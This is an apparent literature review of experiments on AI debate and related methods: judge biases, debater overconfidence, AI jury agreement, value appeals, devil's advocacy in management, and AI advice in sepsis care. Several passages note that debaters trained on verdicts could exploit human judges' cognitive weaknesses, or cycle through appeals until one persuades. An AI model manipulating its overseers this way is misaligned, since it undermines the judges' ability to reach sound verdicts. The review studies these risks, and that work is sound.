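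Human judges leaned the other way, toward the first speaker, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In these debates about detective stories, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. The judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each, so the difference may partly reflect how guilty the suspects in each story looked. An owner can guard against a bias in either direction by holding her debate in both orders, even if she doesn't know which speaker she tends to favor.

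The study mainly tested whether style can sway a verdict, and the researchers registered their hypothesis before collecting data. In most debates, they had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten arguments relied heavily on an early piece of information, contained logical fallacies, used professional jargon or were longer. The rewriting helped the debater accusing the culprit as often as it helped the one accusing the innocent suspect.

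Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. Rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had told the models to use these techniques and had kept only debates in which the rewriting moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Untrained debaters might therefore have less effect, though debaters trained on people's verdicts might have more, since training would strengthen whatever style worked.

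The stories have solutions, but this measure counts votes for the rewritten side whether or not that side is right. Researchers could therefore use it on a question of values. For example, they could give half of a group of owners Alice's case for Sunday opening in plain words and the other half the same case in business jargon.

Some participants resisted the rewriting better than others. The 88 who correctly identified the rewritten side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may be more likely to spot rewriting and to focus on physical evidence, so training judges to do these things might not produce the same gains. An owner weighing profit against family life also has no physical evidence to rely on.

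### Confidence and agreement in policy debates

Experiments on policy questions can also measure how confident the debaters are and how far the judges agree. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on six motions. One motion was to cap any individual's voting rights in a large social media company at 15%. After each of its three speeches in a debate, a model privately estimated its chance of winning.

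The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% at the end, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished with an estimate of at least 75%. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when models knew they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, their estimates rose from 50% to 57.1% during the debate. In an earlier study, college debaters also overestimated their chances, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more.

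Under the original rules a debate ends when one side resigns, and a debater that becomes surer of winning with every speech will not resign. Its confidence is also a poor guide for an owner judging how strong the case for a plan is. Prasad and Nguyen partly fixed this by telling the models to consider why the opponent might win. Average confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% over the debate. Training on wins and losses might also improve the estimates, but they tested only existing models, all from early 2025 or before.

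A jury of six AI models, made up of two copies each of three systems, then judged the 60 debates:

| Jury's vote | Debates |
|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 23 |
| 5 to 1 | 11 |
| 4 to 2 | 19 |
| 3 to 3 | 7 |

On average, about 81% of the jurors voted the same way, but the jury was unanimous in only 38% of debates. Two dissenters were more common than one. This would happen if copies of the same system tended to vote together. If so, the panel had closer to three independent members than six. The researchers also found that jurors could give different verdicts on the same debate, and they left the jury out of their main findings.

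The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, even though the researchers had written the motions to be balanced. The jury may have been biased against change, or these six proposals may have been bad ideas. The researchers could test for bias by reversing the motions, since these questions have no known answers to check the verdicts against. For example, one motion proposed that the G20 countries share a single carbon market rather than each run its own carbon tax, and the reversed motion would propose separate taxes instead. An unbiased jury should favour the same policy under both wordings, while a jury biased against change would tend to reject both motions.

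### Which values the debaters appeal to

Researchers can also study the content of debates about values without asking who should have won. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions, covering questions of fact, value and policy. Each topic had one human debate and debates generated by five AI systems. A language model scored every argument for its appeal to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include security, achievement, tradition and benevolence.

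The human debates drew on an average of 4.9 of the ten values, and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearer within single speeches. The researchers measured the mix of values in each speech with entropy, which is zero if a speech appeals to one value and rises as the appeals spread more evenly over several. Human speeches averaged 1.25, and the AI systems' speeches averaged 1.47 to 1.55. On the topic "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human debaters concentrated on care for other people and the welfare of humanity. One AI system also appealed to pleasure, achievement, security, conformity and novelty.

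Readers noticed the difference. The researchers recruited 120 judges from university debate teams and didn't tell them who had produced each debate. When one of the two debates being compared was human, the judges found it more focused in its values 74% of the time. But they rated GPT-5.4's values as slightly clearer than those in the human debates, at 6.01 against 5.77 on a seven-point scale. The AI debaters' values also changed less from one speech to the next, which could mean the debaters were more consistent or responded less to their opponents.

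The study doesn't treat either pattern as better. If Alice argues for Sunday opening by appealing to income, customers' convenience, the employees' careers and the life of the town, the owner may realise that she cares about something she had overlooked. But she will also find it harder to see which trade-off she is making, because there are 120 ways to rank five values and only two ways to rank two. A debater trained to win may also learn to try one appeal after another until one persuades the judge.

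### Devil's advocates in management

Management researchers were testing organised disagreement on business decisions long before AI debate. In devil's advocacy, one side proposes a plan and the other criticises it, much like an AI debate between a proposer and a critic. In dialectical inquiry, the second side also develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans, much like an AI debate over two rival options. The main difference is that the people arguing usually make the decision together afterwards, so none of them is trying only to win.

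*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes both methods as suggested improvements on following a proposal from staff experts, but notes that previous research had produced conflicting results. In its own experiment, participants devised strategies for a company described in a written case. Schweiger and Finger (1984) questioned whether earlier experiments had implemented either method properly, partly because their own results suggested that the order of presentation might matter. Much of the earlier work had asked people to learn to predict a result from several cues, a task that has a right answer, unlike devising a company's strategy.

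Later experiments were more favourable. According to Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, previous research had found that groups using either form of organised disagreement made better strategic decisions than groups that sought consensus. To find out why, they compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups using either form of disagreement produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. The disagreement seems to have helped groups use abilities they already had. AI debate must also give the judge knowledge that the judge lacks.

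Two experiments in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game instead of a written case, with final-year business students and experienced managers as players. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus. The players were also more satisfied with it, unlike participants in earlier experiments. A game produces results, so nobody has to rate the quality of a recommendation. But the designer's rules determine which strategies succeed, and a real market may reward different ones.

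Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled earlier studies to address the dispute about the two methods. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised past research as showing that both methods improve a group's performance compared with expert advice that involves no conflict. That comparison is close to the one between debate and a single adviser, so it gives some reason to expect that hearing an opponent would help the shop owner with a plan as well as with a question of fact. But the advocates in this research were people of ordinary ability who had not been trained on thousands of verdicts to learn what persuades a judge.

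### AI critics of plans and designs

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that people playing devil's advocate can struggle to argue for views they don't hold, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. This social problem doesn't apply to an AI critic, but if Carro and colleagues are right about sincerity, an AI may also argue less persuasively against its own beliefs.

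Han and Martelaro also describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who added an AI devil's advocate to groups making predictions about risk. The devil's advocate could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions, but the task had answers the researchers could check.

Their own experiment gave 45 design students the open-ended task of improving a website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, and others followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received four objections from an AI critic based on GPT-4.1, each written from the point of view of someone with a stake in the website. These students marked which objections were useful, and the critic used their responses to produce four more.

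Students who had either the written instructions or the critic said they reconsidered more, and made more improvements to their proposals, than students who worked unaided. The critic introduced more conflicting points of view than the instructions did, and students who used it produced and discarded more ideas. Since the instructions alone also made students reconsider, some of the benefit of an opponent may come from being prompted to think about other people's objections. The researchers counted changes to the designs and asked students about their thinking, which doesn't show whether residents would find the new websites better.

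Debaters may not need to compete either. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) had AI agents with different worldviews discuss problems that have no single correct answer, without telling them to win or to reach agreement. Some agents could reflect on each discussion and revise parts of their own instructions. When a judge later compared answers to a common set of questions, these agents did better than those that had not changed. This result reflects the judge's preferences, so it has the same limitation as win rates.

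### Advice on treating sepsis

The quality of a choice is easier to measure in medicine, where doctors broadly agree about what they want for a patient. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how critical care physicians use AI advice about sepsis, a condition in which many patients die because treatment fails to keep enough blood flowing to their organs. The doctors received advice from one AI system that had no opponent and made no arguments, so the study did not test debate. But the researchers measured the doctors' final decisions, and they varied the form of the advice while using the same system.

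The researchers wrote six difficult cases based on real patients. A panel of five specialists rated all 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case, and those with the highest rating counted as optimal. The patients' real outcomes could not provide this standard, because each patient had received only one course of treatment. The 228 doctors then made decisions on four to six cases each, with AI advice on all but one of them:

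| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), but no form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the form of advice matters than that the advice was useful.

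The recommendations were often poor, but many doctors improved on them. Each treatment combined a decision about fluids with one about drugs that raise blood pressure. When the recommendation was bad, doctors chose a neighbouring treatment, one that differed by a single step in either fluids or drugs, in 38.8% of cases. Without advice they did so in 25.5%, though this difference could be due to chance. Neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Some doctors said the recommendation had made them think about the patient again. An experimenter who tested only the AI system would have expected 31.8% of decisions to be optimal and would have missed the doctors' improvements.

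The doctors' complaints suggest problems that a debate might share. One doctor who saw several options to consider was frustrated by "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", which two overconfident debaters would also offer. Among the doctors who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do, and a judge who hears only a critic's objections could feel the same. But a debate also includes reasons and replies, which a list of treatments lacks.

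None of these experiments measured how well people chose a plan after hearing two AI systems compete over it. Researchers could test this by extending the sepsis study with a group of doctors who hear one AI system argue for a treatment and another argue against it, and using the same panel's ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain from 47.1% to 56.3%, they would need about 460 independent decisions in each group, roughly twice the 225 that doctors in this study made without advice. This design would be harder to use for Sunday opening, because the panel would first have to agree on how much a parent's Sunday is worth.
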